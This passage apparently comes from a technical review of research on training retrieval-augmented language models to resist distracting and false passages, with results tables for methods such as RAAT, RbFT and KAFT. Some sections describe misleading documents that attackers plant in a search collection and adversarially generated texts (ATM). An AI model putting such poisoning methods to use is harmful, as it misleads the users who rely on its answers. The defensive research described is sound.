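
- They took the highest-ranked search result that lacked the answer, with or without a second model to re-rank the results.
- They skewed the search away from the answer. Many search engines represent texts as lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar for related texts. Subtracting the answer's embedding from the question's finds passages about the question but not the answer.
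- They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write passages that stayed on the topic, described a hypothetical case, denied a wrong answer or offered one as uncertain.

Ordinary search with re-ranking produced the most distracting passage for about half the questions. Better search therefore has a drawback, because the passages that a strong search engine wrongly ranks highly also tend to lead the model to wrong answers.

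Falcon-3-3B was asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The prompt contained a passage with the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. It also contained one of Claude's passages, which described the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a misconception. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

Across seven models, adding a hard distracting passage (scoring above 0.8) beside the gold passage lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 6 to 11.5 points. A weak one (below 0.2) lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Model size helped only somewhat, as Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy still fell from 81.1 to 75.2 percent with a hard passage.

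### Training on the hardest passages

Amiraz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. One training set used the top five search results, and another used the top five after re-ranking. In the third, the "hard" set, half the examples had one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages available, and the other half had five distracting passages, none with the answer.

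The hard set looked best in the main results. On a test that mixed all three kinds of context equally, training on it raised the 8B model's accuracy on Natural Questions to 49.4 percent, compared with 46.9 percent after training on ordinary search results. The 3B model's largest gain was 7.6 points, on a different benchmark. The paper reports a small loss for the 8B model when the answer was present.

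But a third of that test consisted of deliberately misleading context. The appendix reports scores on ordinary search results alone, and these are less favourable. The table gives "contains" accuracy in percent after training on ordinary results and after training on the hard set.

| Test questions | Model | Answer in results: ordinary training | Hard training | Answer missing: ordinary training | Hard training | All questions: ordinary training | Hard training |
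|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3B | 62.8 | 56.8 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 50.4 | 46.7 |
| | 8B | 66.9 | 61.1 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 54.9 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 3B | 68.2 | 65.7 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 47.4 | 46.2 |
| | 8B | 76.4 | 73.0 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 54.1 | 52.4 |
| TriviaQA | 3B | 82.6 | 84.0 | 11.9 | 23.9 | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| | 8B | 88.5 | 86.8 | 26.9 | 38.8 | 84.3 | 83.6 |
| WebQA | 3B | 58.3 | 60.9 | 9.0 | 16.6 | 45.7 | 49.6 |
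| | 8B | 63.1 | 60.6 | 16.1 | 22.0 | 51.1 | 50.7 |

When the search results contained the answer, hard training lowered the 8B model's accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 3.4 points on average. It lowered the 3B model's accuracy on two and raised it on two. Across all questions, including those where the search missed the answer, the 8B model still did worse on every benchmark, because ordinary search finds the answer most of the time. On Natural Questions, hard training would raise the 8B model's overall accuracy only if the search missed the answer for more than about 46 percent of questions. The scores imply that it missed the answer for about 21 percent.

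When the results contained the answer, hard training lowered a model's accuracy below its level before fine-tuning in only one case, the 8B model on TriviaQA, which fell from 89.5 to 86.8 percent. On Natural Questions, the same model scored 60.1 percent before fine-tuning. Hard training still improved that score, but by 1.0 point, compared with 6.8 points for ordinary training.

It is difficult to say which feature of the hard set caused the losses. Its passages were more misleading, but half its examples also lacked the answer, compared with about a fifth for ordinary search results. Each example also included at most one passage chosen as relevant, whereas several ordinary results may agree on an answer. A model trained on few examples of such agreement is less likely to learn to rely on it. Models also tend to do best on the kind of context they were trained on, which would help explain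 why the largest losses were on Natural Questions, the source of the training data.

### Random passages or hard ones?

Whether random passages are a useful test depends on the model. Jin and colleagues put one gold passage in the prompt and added increasing numbers of passages without the answer, taken either at random or from one of three search engines. Accuracy generally fell as more passages were added, and fell most with those from E5, the strongest engine. On Natural Questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model in 2024, handled random passages well but not those from search engines, so a test with random passages alone would have made it look robust.

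Llama-2-13B had the opposite weakness. Prompted without fine-tuning, it scored 29.6 percent on Natural Questions with no passage, 31.0 with a low-ranked one and 22.0 with a random one. Low-ranked passages sometimes contain the answer, which partly explains the difference. Random text also often disrupted the model without supplying a wrong answer to copy. Among the errors Yoran and colleagues examined, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77 percent of the time for low-ranked passages and only 37 percent for random ones.

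Training seems to help most with the kind of noise it contains. When Yoran and colleagues added low-ranked and random passages to the training data, scores rose by an average of 3.2 points on random passages but only 0.4 on low-ranked ones. Jin and colleagues found that a model trained on results from E5 transferred better to BGE, a similar engine, than to a less similar one, and that training on results from two engines worked best overall.

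None of these studies compared random and hard passages in training at the same proportion of noise. The sensible default is still to take most of the noise from the search system the model will be used with, since that is the kind of noise it will receive.

Jin and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no training. They placed the highest-ranked passages at the beginning and end of the context, which models attend to most, and this helped when there were many passages. However, Cuconasu (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that such rearrangements did no better than random shuffling in realistic conditions, because a poor position reduces the influence of distracting passages as well as relevant ones.

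### Should the model judge relevance first?

The fine-tuned models in these comparisons learned only to produce the target answer, so any judgement of relevance stayed implicit. The alternative is to add an explicit step that assesses the passages before the system answers.

Yoran and colleagues tested a simple filter that uses a separate model of 407 million parameters to judge whether one text follows from another. The system answered each question with and without the passage, and kept the answer given with the passage only if the passage supported it. On 2WikiMQA, this raised Llama-2-13B's F1 with random passages from 17.5 to 32.0, the same as its score with no passage. But with the top search result, the filter cut F1 from 53.1 to 39.0, removing two thirds of the benefit of searching. The team examined helpful passages that the filter had rejected and found that it had misjudged about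 half of them.

Jin and colleagues instead trained models to judge which passages were relevant as part of their answer. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 50,000 examples from four datasets. Each example included up to 40 passages retrieved by E5. They trained one version to give only the answer and another to first write a paragraph identifying the relevant passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the paragraphs used to train the second version, with instructions to explain the answer from its own knowledge if no passage supported it.

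On datasets not used in training, the answer-only model beat both the ordinary chat model and a model trained without passages, and the model with the explicit step did better still. When asked which English chemist discovered the most elements, the answer-only model named William Ramsay. The model with the explicit step found a passage crediting Humphry Davy with nine and answered correctly.

This doesn't prove that judging relevance caused the improvement. The explicit version also learned from a stronger model's reasoning and could write up to 256 tokens per question instead of 32. Training it to write equally long explanations that didn't assess relevance would have been a useful control.

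Jin and colleagues' clean condition is ordinary search results, since they did not train a model on gold passages alone. In a separate test, they added the 50,000 answer-only examples to 200,000 general chat examples when training Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy rose from 56.9 to 60.3 percent on Natural Questions and from 71.6 to 74.8 percent on TriviaQA. The model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general conversation, fell from 5.9 to 5.6. The paper describes the model's general ability as maintained, but the drop may reflect a small loss of ability outside question answering.

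Shen and colleagues argue that an explicit step can be unnecessary because it slows the system down, requires extra labels and lets an early mistake carry through to the answer, but they did not train a model with such a step for comparison. Their case is strongest for simple questions with a single passage, where answer-only training came close to full robustness. With dozens of passages, the results favour a written analysis. Unlike a filter that discards passages, it leaves every passage in the prompt, so the model may still recover from a wrong judgement.

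## Can a model learn to resist passages that state a wrong answer without losing accuracy on correct ones?

A counterfactual passage, unlike a distracting one, gives an answer of the right type, such as the wrong Pink Floyd album, so it can look just like a true passage. A model that learns to rely less on such passages might also rely less on true ones.

In the experiments so far, models learned a good deal of resistance to passages that state a wrong answer and lost little accuracy on correct ones. In the closest comparisons, accuracy on correct passages or ordinary search results fell by about 2 points or less. But models fine-tuned only on partly defective search results gained no accuracy on unaltered ones, although fine-tuning normally improves it.

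### The pull of a false statement

Language models tend to repeat words from their prompts, relevant or not. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, called this contextual entrainment and measured it in five models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B. Even a single random word, such as "Promotion", became a more likely answer when it appeared before the question.

False statements had a stronger effect on the model than true ones. Before asking it which continent Greece is on, the researchers gave it either "Japan is in Asia" or "Japan is in Africa". The false sentence raised the model's score for "Africa" more than the true one raised its score for "Asia". Neither sentence is about Greece, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model gives a false answer because the context states it. It does suggest that training has to overcome a general tendency to copy from the context,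 which false text strengthens.

Tu and colleagues measured how much flawed passages reduce the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B. With the top five search results in its prompt, the model scored 43.8 percent in exact match. When each result had a 40 percent chance of being replaced by a flawed passage, the score fell to 38.2 percent with distracting passages, 38.3 with irrelevant ones and 32.8 with counterfactual ones. But when all five results were replaced, the model scored lower with irrelevant passages (7.1 percent) than with counterfactual ones (9.0 percent).

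Models also repeat falsehoods from passages when they could have answered correctly without them. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.7 percent of questions correctly with no passage. It adopted the false answer 35.7 percent of the time with one corrupted passage, 54.0 percent with two and 72.0 percent with three. Some models resist false passages much better than others without special training. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored 93 percent unaided but 9 percent with documents containing factual errors, while GPT-4o-mini scored 71 percent with such documents.

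### How researchers write false passages

Swapping the answer for another name of the same type, such as Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan, is easy but often makes the passage incoherent. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, found this problem in 27.5 percent of a sample of swapped passages. In one, Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret, but his wife was still Gaye Raymond, who was married to the real founder, Roy Raymond. A swap can also leave the passage true, as when Mark Twain replaces Samuel Clemens.

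Hong and colleagues therefore had language models rewrite the passages, using GPT-3.5 for training data and GPT-4 for test data. Each new passage had to stay relevant and similar in length but no longer support the correct answer. In about a quarter of its rewrites, GPT-4 only changed names to others that fit the context. In the rest, it edited nearby sentences, added supporting detail or rewrote most of the passage.

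Tu and colleagues split the work into two steps:

1. They gave Llama-3.2-3B the question, the correct answer and the search results, and asked for a misleading wrong answer of the same type, such as another person or place.
2. They had the same model rewrite each search result, replacing everything related to the correct answer with the wrong one and keeping the style similar.

The second step uses one wrong answer throughout, so the false passages tend to agree with each other. *NOVA* (2026) instead prompts for five passages written from scratch, each with its own counterfactual answer. These may contradict each other, which gives a model a clue it lacks when the passages agree.

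Both swaps and rewrites can fail unnoticed. *In RAG We Trust?* corrects an earlier version of its experiment, whose supposedly clean condition contained one corrupted passage. A rule that changed numbers was meant to corrupt three passages at a time but did so in only 6 percent of cases.

One of the examples that Tu and colleagues present as counterfactual seems to have a similar problem. The question is which Canadian city was home to the group that took over the silverware firm Roden Brothers in 1953, and the answer is Montreal. The passages correctly state that the Roden brothers founded their firm in Toronto, and they name the buyer, Henry Birks and Sons, but not its city. Since they state no wrong answer to the question, they are distracting passages rather than counterfactual ones. The original search results presumably never mentioned Montreal, so the rewriting model had nothing to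 replace.

*FIDES* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. GPT-4 rewrites only the part of the passage that contains the answer, an automatic check confirms that the new answer is the same type as the original, and people then verify the result.

### Training a detector alongside the reader

Hong and colleagues trained a model to detect false passages while it learned to answer questions. They used Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), an older design in which an encoder reads the question with each passage separately and a decoder writes an answer from all the encoded passages. They added a discriminator, a single layer that estimates whether an encoded passage is perturbed. Training the encoder for both tasks builds information about perturbation into the representations that the decoder uses.

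For $M$ passages, the training loss is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid H) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{BCE}(p_m, t_m) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{contra}}
$$

The first term rewards the correct answer $y$ given the encoded passages $H$. The second is binary cross-entropy, which penalises the discriminator when its estimate $p_m$ differs from the true label $t_m$ (perturbed or original). The third compares perturbed passages with original ones for the same question, so that the discriminator can't do well by labelling every passage original.

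The table gives exact match scores on Natural Questions when the team replaced the correct answer with a wrong one in a growing share of the top five search results. The team also tried adding the discriminator's verdicts to GPT-3.5's prompt.

| Model | 0% perturbed | 15% | 25% | 35% | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 | 14.7 |
| FiD with discriminator | 63.2 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 36.4 | |
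| GPT-3.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 | 36.8 |
| GPT-3.5 with FiD's verdicts | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 | |

The discriminator lowered FiD's score on unaltered search results by 0.1 points. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4 rewrote passages for the other conditions, the drop on unaltered results was 0.8 points, or two questions out of 256.

The loss of accuracy on correct passages was probably small because the discriminator rarely flagged them. When a quarter of the passages were perturbed, it was right about 95.8 percent of the passages it flagged, and it caught 64.8 percent of all perturbed passages. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 1 percent of correct passages. GPT-3.5, when prompted to find the perturbed passages, wrongly flagged about 36 percent of correct ones and caught fewer of the perturbed ones.

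It is less clear what the discriminator had learned to detect. It judged each passage separately, so it couldn't compare them, and FiD could answer only 14.7 percent of the questions from its weights. Yet the discriminator caught nearly two thirds of the false passages. Recognising a wrong answer is easier than recalling the right one, which may explain part of the difference. But clumsy swaps like the one about Victoria's Secret are also easy to detect without knowing the answer.

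Hong and colleagues take the discriminator's success on TriviaQA, a dataset it was not trained on, as evidence against such shortcuts. This evidence is weak because they perturbed the TriviaQA passages by the same method, so a shortcut could work there too.

Tests with rewritten passages gave mixed results. After training on GPT-3.5's rewrites, the discriminator detected GPT-4's rewrites about as well as it had detected swaps. It raised FiD's average accuracy by 5.6 points on TriviaQA but by only 1.3 points on Natural Questions, compared with 4.7 for swaps on the same 256 Natural Questions examples. Training on swaps and rewrites together let one model handle both, so including more than one kind of falsehood seems sensible.

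### Training on whichever passage causes the most trouble

In 2024, Fang and colleagues proposed retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training (RAAT), which concentrates on whatever the model currently handles worst. Each training question comes in four versions: with a gold passage alone, or with the gold passage plus a distracting, irrelevant or counterfactual one. To make the counterfactual passage, they took a second gold passage and replaced its answer with a wrong one.

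At each step, the method computes the loss on all four versions and uses the largest and smallest:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \mathcal{L}_{\max} + 0.1\,(\mathcal{L}_{\max} - \mathcal{L}_{\min})^2
$$

Suppose the loss is 0.2 with the gold passage alone and 1.2 with the counterfactual passage added, and the losses on the other two versions fall in between. Then $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = 1.2 + 0.1 \times 1.0^2 = 1.3$. The squared term is meant to make the model perform equally well on all four versions. In principle it could harm clean accuracy, because a model can narrow the gap by getting worse at the easiest version.

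The noise-classification task adds a small layer that predicts which of the four versions the model is reading. The total loss is $2\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification loss.

Fang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 4,500 questions and tested it on 3,000. The table gives exact match.

| Training | Gold passage alone | Gold + irrelevant | Gold + distracting | Gold + counterfactual |
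|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| Gold passages | 74.0 | 72.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 73.8 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| All four versions of each question | 80.2 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| RAAT | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 82.1 |

RAAT beat the clean-trained baseline by 9.0 points on gold passages, the condition the baseline was trained on. RAAT's classification task and squared term explain little of this gain. Without the classification task, RAAT still scored 82.8 percent on gold passages. Without the squared term it scored 83.0 percent, so the squared term did no visible harm. Simply training on all four versions of each question gave 80.2 percent.

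That simpler method used four times as many examples as clean training, and RAAT also processed four versions of every question, so some of the gain may come from training on each question more times. A baseline trained on four different gold passages per question would have tested this.

*Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025), an independent rerun, found no such advantage when it trained several Llama and Qwen models and tested them on ordinary search results. Across four benchmarks, RAAT averaged 40.6 percent exact match with Llama 2 7B, compared with 39.3 after training on gold passages where available and 41.7 after training on the top search result. With the stronger Llama 3 8B, RAAT scored 44.3 percent, below both gold training (46.0) and top-result training (49.2). These tests included no deliberately false passages, so they provide little evidence about resistance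 to falsehoods. But they suggest that RAAT's 9-point gain on clean passages came from its particular setup.

RAAT also has an easier task than a system whose search has failed completely. The prompt always contains a gold passage, so the model must choose between a true answer and a false one but never has to answer from its weights alone.

RAAT selects from passages written in advance. *ATM* (2024) instead trains a second model to write misleading documents. This attacker learns to write documents that make the correct answer less likely, while the answering model is trained to give the correct answer anyway. The two models train in turns, so the misleading documents should become harder to resist as the answering model improves.

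### Detecting defects and answering despite them

Robust fine-tuning (RbFT), published by Tu and colleagues in January 2025, combines two tasks. Both start with a question and its top five search results. With probability $\tau$, the method replaces each result with a defective passage. Distracting passages come from below rank 50 in the search results, irrelevant ones from anywhere in Wikipedia, and counterfactual ones from the two-step rewriting process.

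In the first task, defect detection, the model labels each passage as helpful for answering the question, possibly relevant but unhelpful, irrelevant, or containing incorrect information. In the second task, utility extraction, the model sees a similarly altered set of passages and must answer correctly. At test time the model only answers the question, so RbFT takes roughly 0.2 seconds per question, about as long as an ordinary system.

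The team sampled 20,000 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and held out a tenth for validation. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA for two passes over the data, using values of $\tau$ from 0.2 to 1.0. If the five values they list were equally common, only about 8 percent of the training examples would have kept all five original results.

On 3,000 test questions with unaltered search results, RbFT raised Llama's exact match from 43.8 to 48.4 percent and Qwen's from 41.8 to 45.4 percent. When every passage was counterfactual, it raised Llama's exact match from 9.0 to 33.8 percent and Qwen's from 8.9 to 25.1 percent.

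Four existing methods, which filter, compare or explain the passages when answering, all did worse than the ordinary system on unaltered search results. With Llama, they scored between 32.1 and 39.4 percent. AstuteRAG, which has the model reconcile the search results with its own knowledge, did best of the four against false passages. It scored 19.6 percent when every passage was counterfactual and took about 17 times as long per question as RbFT.

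Llama's 33.8 percent is surprisingly high. Before training, the model scored only 26.5 percent with no passages, and ignoring the false passages would only restore that closed-book accuracy. Fine-tuning probably raised closed-book accuracy by teaching the model the expected answer format. But even after training, Llama scored only 28.2 percent with irrelevant passages, so the false ones seem to have helped.

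Tu and colleagues suggest that related text helps the model recall what it has already learned. False passages can also narrow the options. If the question is which of two airports is closer to its city and every passage names the wrong one, a model that rejects that answer can choose the other. Some rewritten passages may also have kept the correct answer.

Another reason for caution is that the same 3-billion-parameter model wrote the false passages for both training and testing. RbFT may have learned to recognise that model's style as well as its falsehoods, and false passages written by people would lack this clue. Hong and colleagues used different models for training and testing, which was a better check.

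### What the two tasks do separately

The most useful evidence on clean accuracy comes from RbFT's ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Tu and colleagues trained models on each task separately, for the same number of steps as the full method. Training on detection alone would have taught the models to give verdicts instead of answers, so the researchers combined it with ordinary question answering from unaltered search results.

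| Model | Training | Unaltered results | 40% counterfactual | All counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 43.8 | 32.8 | 9.0 |
| | Answering from defective results | 42.7 | 39.9 | 30.3 |
| | Detection + answering from unaltered results | 49.7 | 41.3 | 22.7 |
| | Detection + answering from defective results (RbFT) | 48.4 | 44.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen | None | 41.8 | 30.4 | 8.9 |
| | Answering from defective results | 41.5 | 37.1 | 21.6 |
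| | Detection + answering from unaltered results | 45.5 | 37.8 | 16.4 |
| | Detection + answering from defective results (RbFT) | 45.4 | 40.4 | 25.1 |

The last two rows for each model differ only in whether the answering examples contained defective passages. Including them lowered Llama's accuracy on unaltered results by 1.3 points, or about 39 of the 3,000 questions, and Qwen's by 0.1 points. When every passage was counterfactual, including them raised Llama's accuracy by 11.1 points and Qwen's by 8.7.

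Llama improved slightly more when it was trained to answer only from unaltered search results, so the rise from 43.8 to 48.4 percent is not evidence that training on false passages made it better at using ordinary results. Compared with this baseline, RbFT lowered accuracy slightly for Llama and hardly at all for Qwen. The baseline isn't strictly clean-trained, because its detection task included defective passages.

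Fine-tuning only on answering from defective results left both models slightly less accurate than before, and 7.0 and 4.0 points below the models fine-tuned on both detection and answering from unaltered results. Not all of that gap is due to the defective passages, since the better models were also trained on detection.

Adding detection to the defective answering examples recovered 5.7 points for Llama and 3.9 for Qwen. Learning to label sound passages as helpful may have kept the models using them. The gain may instead have come from training on fewer defective answering examples, because the number of training steps was fixed and detection took up some of them. The ablation doesn't include a model trained on a mixture of sound and defective answering examples without detection, which would help separate these explanations.

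Whether the full method is worth using depends on how many passages are false. If Llama's accuracy changes linearly between the first two columns, RbFT overtakes the version with unaltered answering examples once about one passage in eight is counterfactual. That is probably rare in a search over Wikipedia, but less so when an attacker can add documents to the collection. There was little reason to use defective answering examples for distracting passages. When 40 percent of the results were distracting, Llama scored 44.5 percent with those examples and 45.2 percent without them, and Qwen's two scores were almost equal.

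These clean figures all come from ordinary search results, so a loss on gold passages could still be larger. *Towards Building a Robust Knowledge Intensive Question Answering Model* (Hong, Shao and colleagues, 2024), a small study, found no loss on gold passages, but its training noise was milder and included no deliberately false answers. The study removed short stretches of text, many containing the answer, from some training passages and swapped neighbouring words in others. Baichuan2-13B fine-tuned on these passages reached 96.9 percent accuracy on gold passages, compared with 96.1 percent for the same model fine-tuned on unaltered passages. When a false statement accompanied the gold passage, accuracy was 79.1 percent with the noise and 75.8 percent without it. Fine-tuning on unaltered passages had already raised that second score from 67.7 to 75.8 percent, so most of the improvement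 did not come from the noise.

### Rewarding the model for trusting its memory

The methods so far train a model to reproduce a given answer. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several answers of its own, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common version, called GRPO, gives each answer an advantage based on its reward $R_i$ compared with those of the other answers to the same question:

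$$
A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \varepsilon}
$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When a false passage is in the prompt, a model may write no correct answers, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) addresses this with Knowledgeable-R1, which has the model answer each question with and without the passage and compares the two sets of answers. If the answer from memory is right and the one based on the passage is wrong, training makes the memory answer more likely even with the passage in the prompt. The method also reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory, so that the model doesn't stop using its memory.

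The training data contained equal numbers of correct and false contexts. The table averages exact match over three sets of questions, which involve single-step reasoning, multi-step reasoning and multiple conflicts.

| Model | Training | Correct context | False context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 68.8 | 10.9 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 74.8 | 22.6 |
| | GRPO | 78.3 | 24.2 |
| | Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2 | 36.9 |
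| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 67.8 | 21.4 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 75.3 | 38.0 |
| | GRPO | 80.1 | 38.8 |
| | Knowledgeable-R1 | 78.0 | 47.0 |

Compared with GRPO, the method gained 12.7 and 8.2 points on false contexts and lost 1.2 and 2.1 on correct ones. The abstract reports no degradation, but an appendix discusses the loss. All the trained models had the same false contexts in their training data, so the table shows how much accuracy is lost by relying more on memory, not by adding false contexts to the training data.

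A second experiment, with Qwen and the multi-step questions, comes closer to measuring that. When 1 percent of the training contexts were false, GRPO scored 73.6 percent on correct contexts and 14.3 percent on false ones. Those scores rose to 74.9 and 20.0 percent when 25 percent of the training contexts were false, and to 77.6 and 26.9 percent when half were. Knowledgeable-R1 also improved on both kinds of context as the false share grew.

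Accuracy with correct contexts rose, whereas it should have fallen if false contexts had taught the model to distrust correct ones. It possibly rose because, under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question when all its answers earn the same reward. Correct contexts make many questions easy, so replacing some of them with false ones may have given the model more to learn from.

The remaining loss from relying on memory also seems adjustable. On the questions with multiple conflicts, giving twice as much weight to answers based on the context raised Knowledgeable-R1's accuracy on correct contexts from 75.5 to 78.0 percent, slightly above GRPO's 77.4. Its accuracy on false contexts fell from 37.3 to 32.7 percent, still 13 points higher than GRPO's.

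## What should the model be taught to answer when a passage is false?

RbFT and most of the other methods described so far train the model to give the true answer when a passage is false. A developer could instead train it to repeat the passage's answer, or to decline to answer. The best choice depends mainly on where the passages come from, because the model can't always distinguish a false passage from a true one that contains new information.

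Training a model to follow its passages seems to reduce its accuracy on sound ones only slightly. Training it to refuse often reduces accuracy more, because the model also refuses questions it could have answered. No technique has yet done best on gold, conflicting and irrelevant passages at once.

### One question, three target answers

*Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a question about how many countries belong to OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. One document puts the number at 14 as of May 2017, and another at 15 as of June 2018.

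Suppose a model learned in training that the number of members is 14. Later in 2017, someone asks for the number and the search system returns a false passage giving 20. In June 2018, someone asks again and the system returns a true passage giving 15.

| The model has learned to | False passage in 2017 (20 members) | True passage in 2018 (15 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Resist (give the true answer) | 14, correct | 14, wrong |
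| Follow (give the passage's answer) | 20, wrong | 15, correct |
| Abstain (refuse or report a conflict) | No answer, error avoided | No answer, correct answer lost |

Suppose a model has learned that the answer to a question is 14, a false passage gives 20, and a true passage gives 15. Both passages contradict what the model learned, so if training rewards it for answering 14 when the passage gives 20, it may also answer 14 when the passage gives 15. The model can tell the two passages apart only if it has some other clue, such as a date, a second passage or an implausibly large change.

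Without special training, models tend to change their answers about the wrong facts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), a keynote, describes tests with altered passages about facts that never change, facts that change over time and disputed facts. Models readily changed their answers about permanent facts to match the passages but did so less readily for facts that change regularly, which is the opposite of what an ideal model would do.

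### When each answer makes sense

Teaching the model to follow the passage works well when documents are private or recently updated. An assistant that answers questions about a company's travel policy should use the current policy, even if it learned something different in training. Following the passage also works well when the goal is to report what a source says. A program that extracts information from clinical notes should record the symptoms a patient reported, even if they seem medically unlikely. But a model trained this way also repeats the errors in its documents, including any that an attacker has planted.

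Resisting the false passage is better with unreliable sources, such as a collection that strangers can edit, as long as the questions concern stable, well-known facts. It works only if the model already knows the answer.

Abstaining makes sense when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer, as in medicine. Park and Lee consider "conflict" the ideal response when documents disagree, because the model can't be sure which is right. They also point out that after a refusal, the system can search again or answer without documents.

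A model can combine these options by giving the passage's answer and adding that it conflicts with what the model learned in training, which leaves the decision to the reader. But this is little help if another program uses the answer without the warning.

### Seven requirements for using context

*Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) favours following the passage. It calls a fact known if the model can answer the question correctly without a passage, and lists seven things an ideal model should do.

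For all questions, it should:

1. answer correctly from the original passage
2. still answer correctly when someone adds distracting text to the passage
3. change its answer to match a relevant passage that conflicts with its weights

For known facts, it should:

4. answer correctly with no passage
5. answer correctly with an irrelevant passage

For unknown facts, it should:

6. answer wrongly or reply "unanswerable" with no passage
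7. give the same answer with an irrelevant passage as with none

The third requirement contradicts the definition of robustness that Shen and colleagues proposed in the same year. If a passage places the song "Time" on *Wish You Were Here*, Shaier and colleagues want the model to name that album, while Shen and colleagues want it to answer as if it had seen no passage. A model cannot do both, so a score on counterfactual passages means little unless the reader knows which answer counted as correct.

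Shaier and colleagues tested 15 systems and found that those more easily distracted by noise were often better at following conflicting passages. On known facts in the science dataset SciQ, the three small models that handled distracting text best followed conflicting passages 63 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 75 percent for the other three. The more easily distracted models may follow conflicting passages more often because they pay more attention to everything in the passage.

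However, the same six models did not show this pattern on medical exam questions. RoBERTa did best with distracting text and second best with conflicting passages, and ALBERT did worst with both, so being good at one doesn't have to make a model worse at the other.

### Following relevant passages and ignoring the rest

Knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT) trains both skills together. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, wanted a model to trust a relevant passage over its weights, but its weights over an irrelevant passage. For a question $q$ and a passage $c$, the target is

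$$
M'(c, q) =
\begin{cases}
\text{the passage's answer} & \text{if } c \text{ answers } q \\
M(q) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

where $M$ is the model before fine-tuning and $M'$ is the model after it. One of their training questions asks in which country Warsaw Pact officials met to dissolve the alliance. The correct answer is Hungary, and a language model supplied Russia as a believable false answer.

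| Passage | Target answer |
|---|---|
| Relevant | Hungary (from context) |
| Counterfactual | Russia (from context) |
| Irrelevant | The original model's own answer (irrelevant context) |
| None | The original model's own answer (empty context) |

The words in brackets are part of the target, so the model also learns to report where its answer came from. When the passage is irrelevant, the target is the original model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. This avoids teaching the model to state facts it doesn't know.

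Li and colleagues trained T5 models with 3 and 13 billion parameters and PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion. They compared KAFT with what they called noisy fine-tuning, in which the target is always the correct answer, even if the passage doesn't support it. Yoran, Shen and their colleagues later used the same kind of target for passages that lacked the answer.

After KAFT, the largest PaLM model followed counterfactual passages 24 times as often as it did after noisy fine-tuning, and it was 6 times as good at not copying answers from irrelevant passages. Its accuracy on regular passages, which were TriviaQA search results rather than gold passages, was about the same with either method.

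Training on correct answers that the passage didn't support seems to have taught models to ignore passages. The table shows how often two models followed counterfactual passages on questions they could answer unaided. None of these training sets included counterfactual passages.

| Training | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | 15% | 37% |
| KAFT without counterfactual passages | 33% | 54% |
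| The same, without TriviaQA | 52% | 69% |

TriviaQA's passages often mention the answer without supporting it, so leaving them out made the training data more consistent.

This suggests a loss that ordinary tests of clean accuracy could miss. If a benchmark asks about facts the model already knows, the model can score well while ignoring the passage. The loss would appear only when the passage contains facts the model doesn't know. A test of clean accuracy should therefore include true passages about facts the model did not learn in training.

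### Newer attempts to train faithfulness

Researchers have continued to build training data that teaches models to follow the passage. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides 99,094 examples made by automatically swapping names and other details. *SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) had Llama 3 8B generate examples of faithful and unfaithful answers, then trained it to tell them apart. On tests with conflicting passages, this improved the model's use of the passage by 6.2 percent over the best competing method.

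Following a false passage is harder when the model must combine it with other knowledge. For example, to answer which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy, the model has to use the false location of Paris but still recall that the tower is in Paris.

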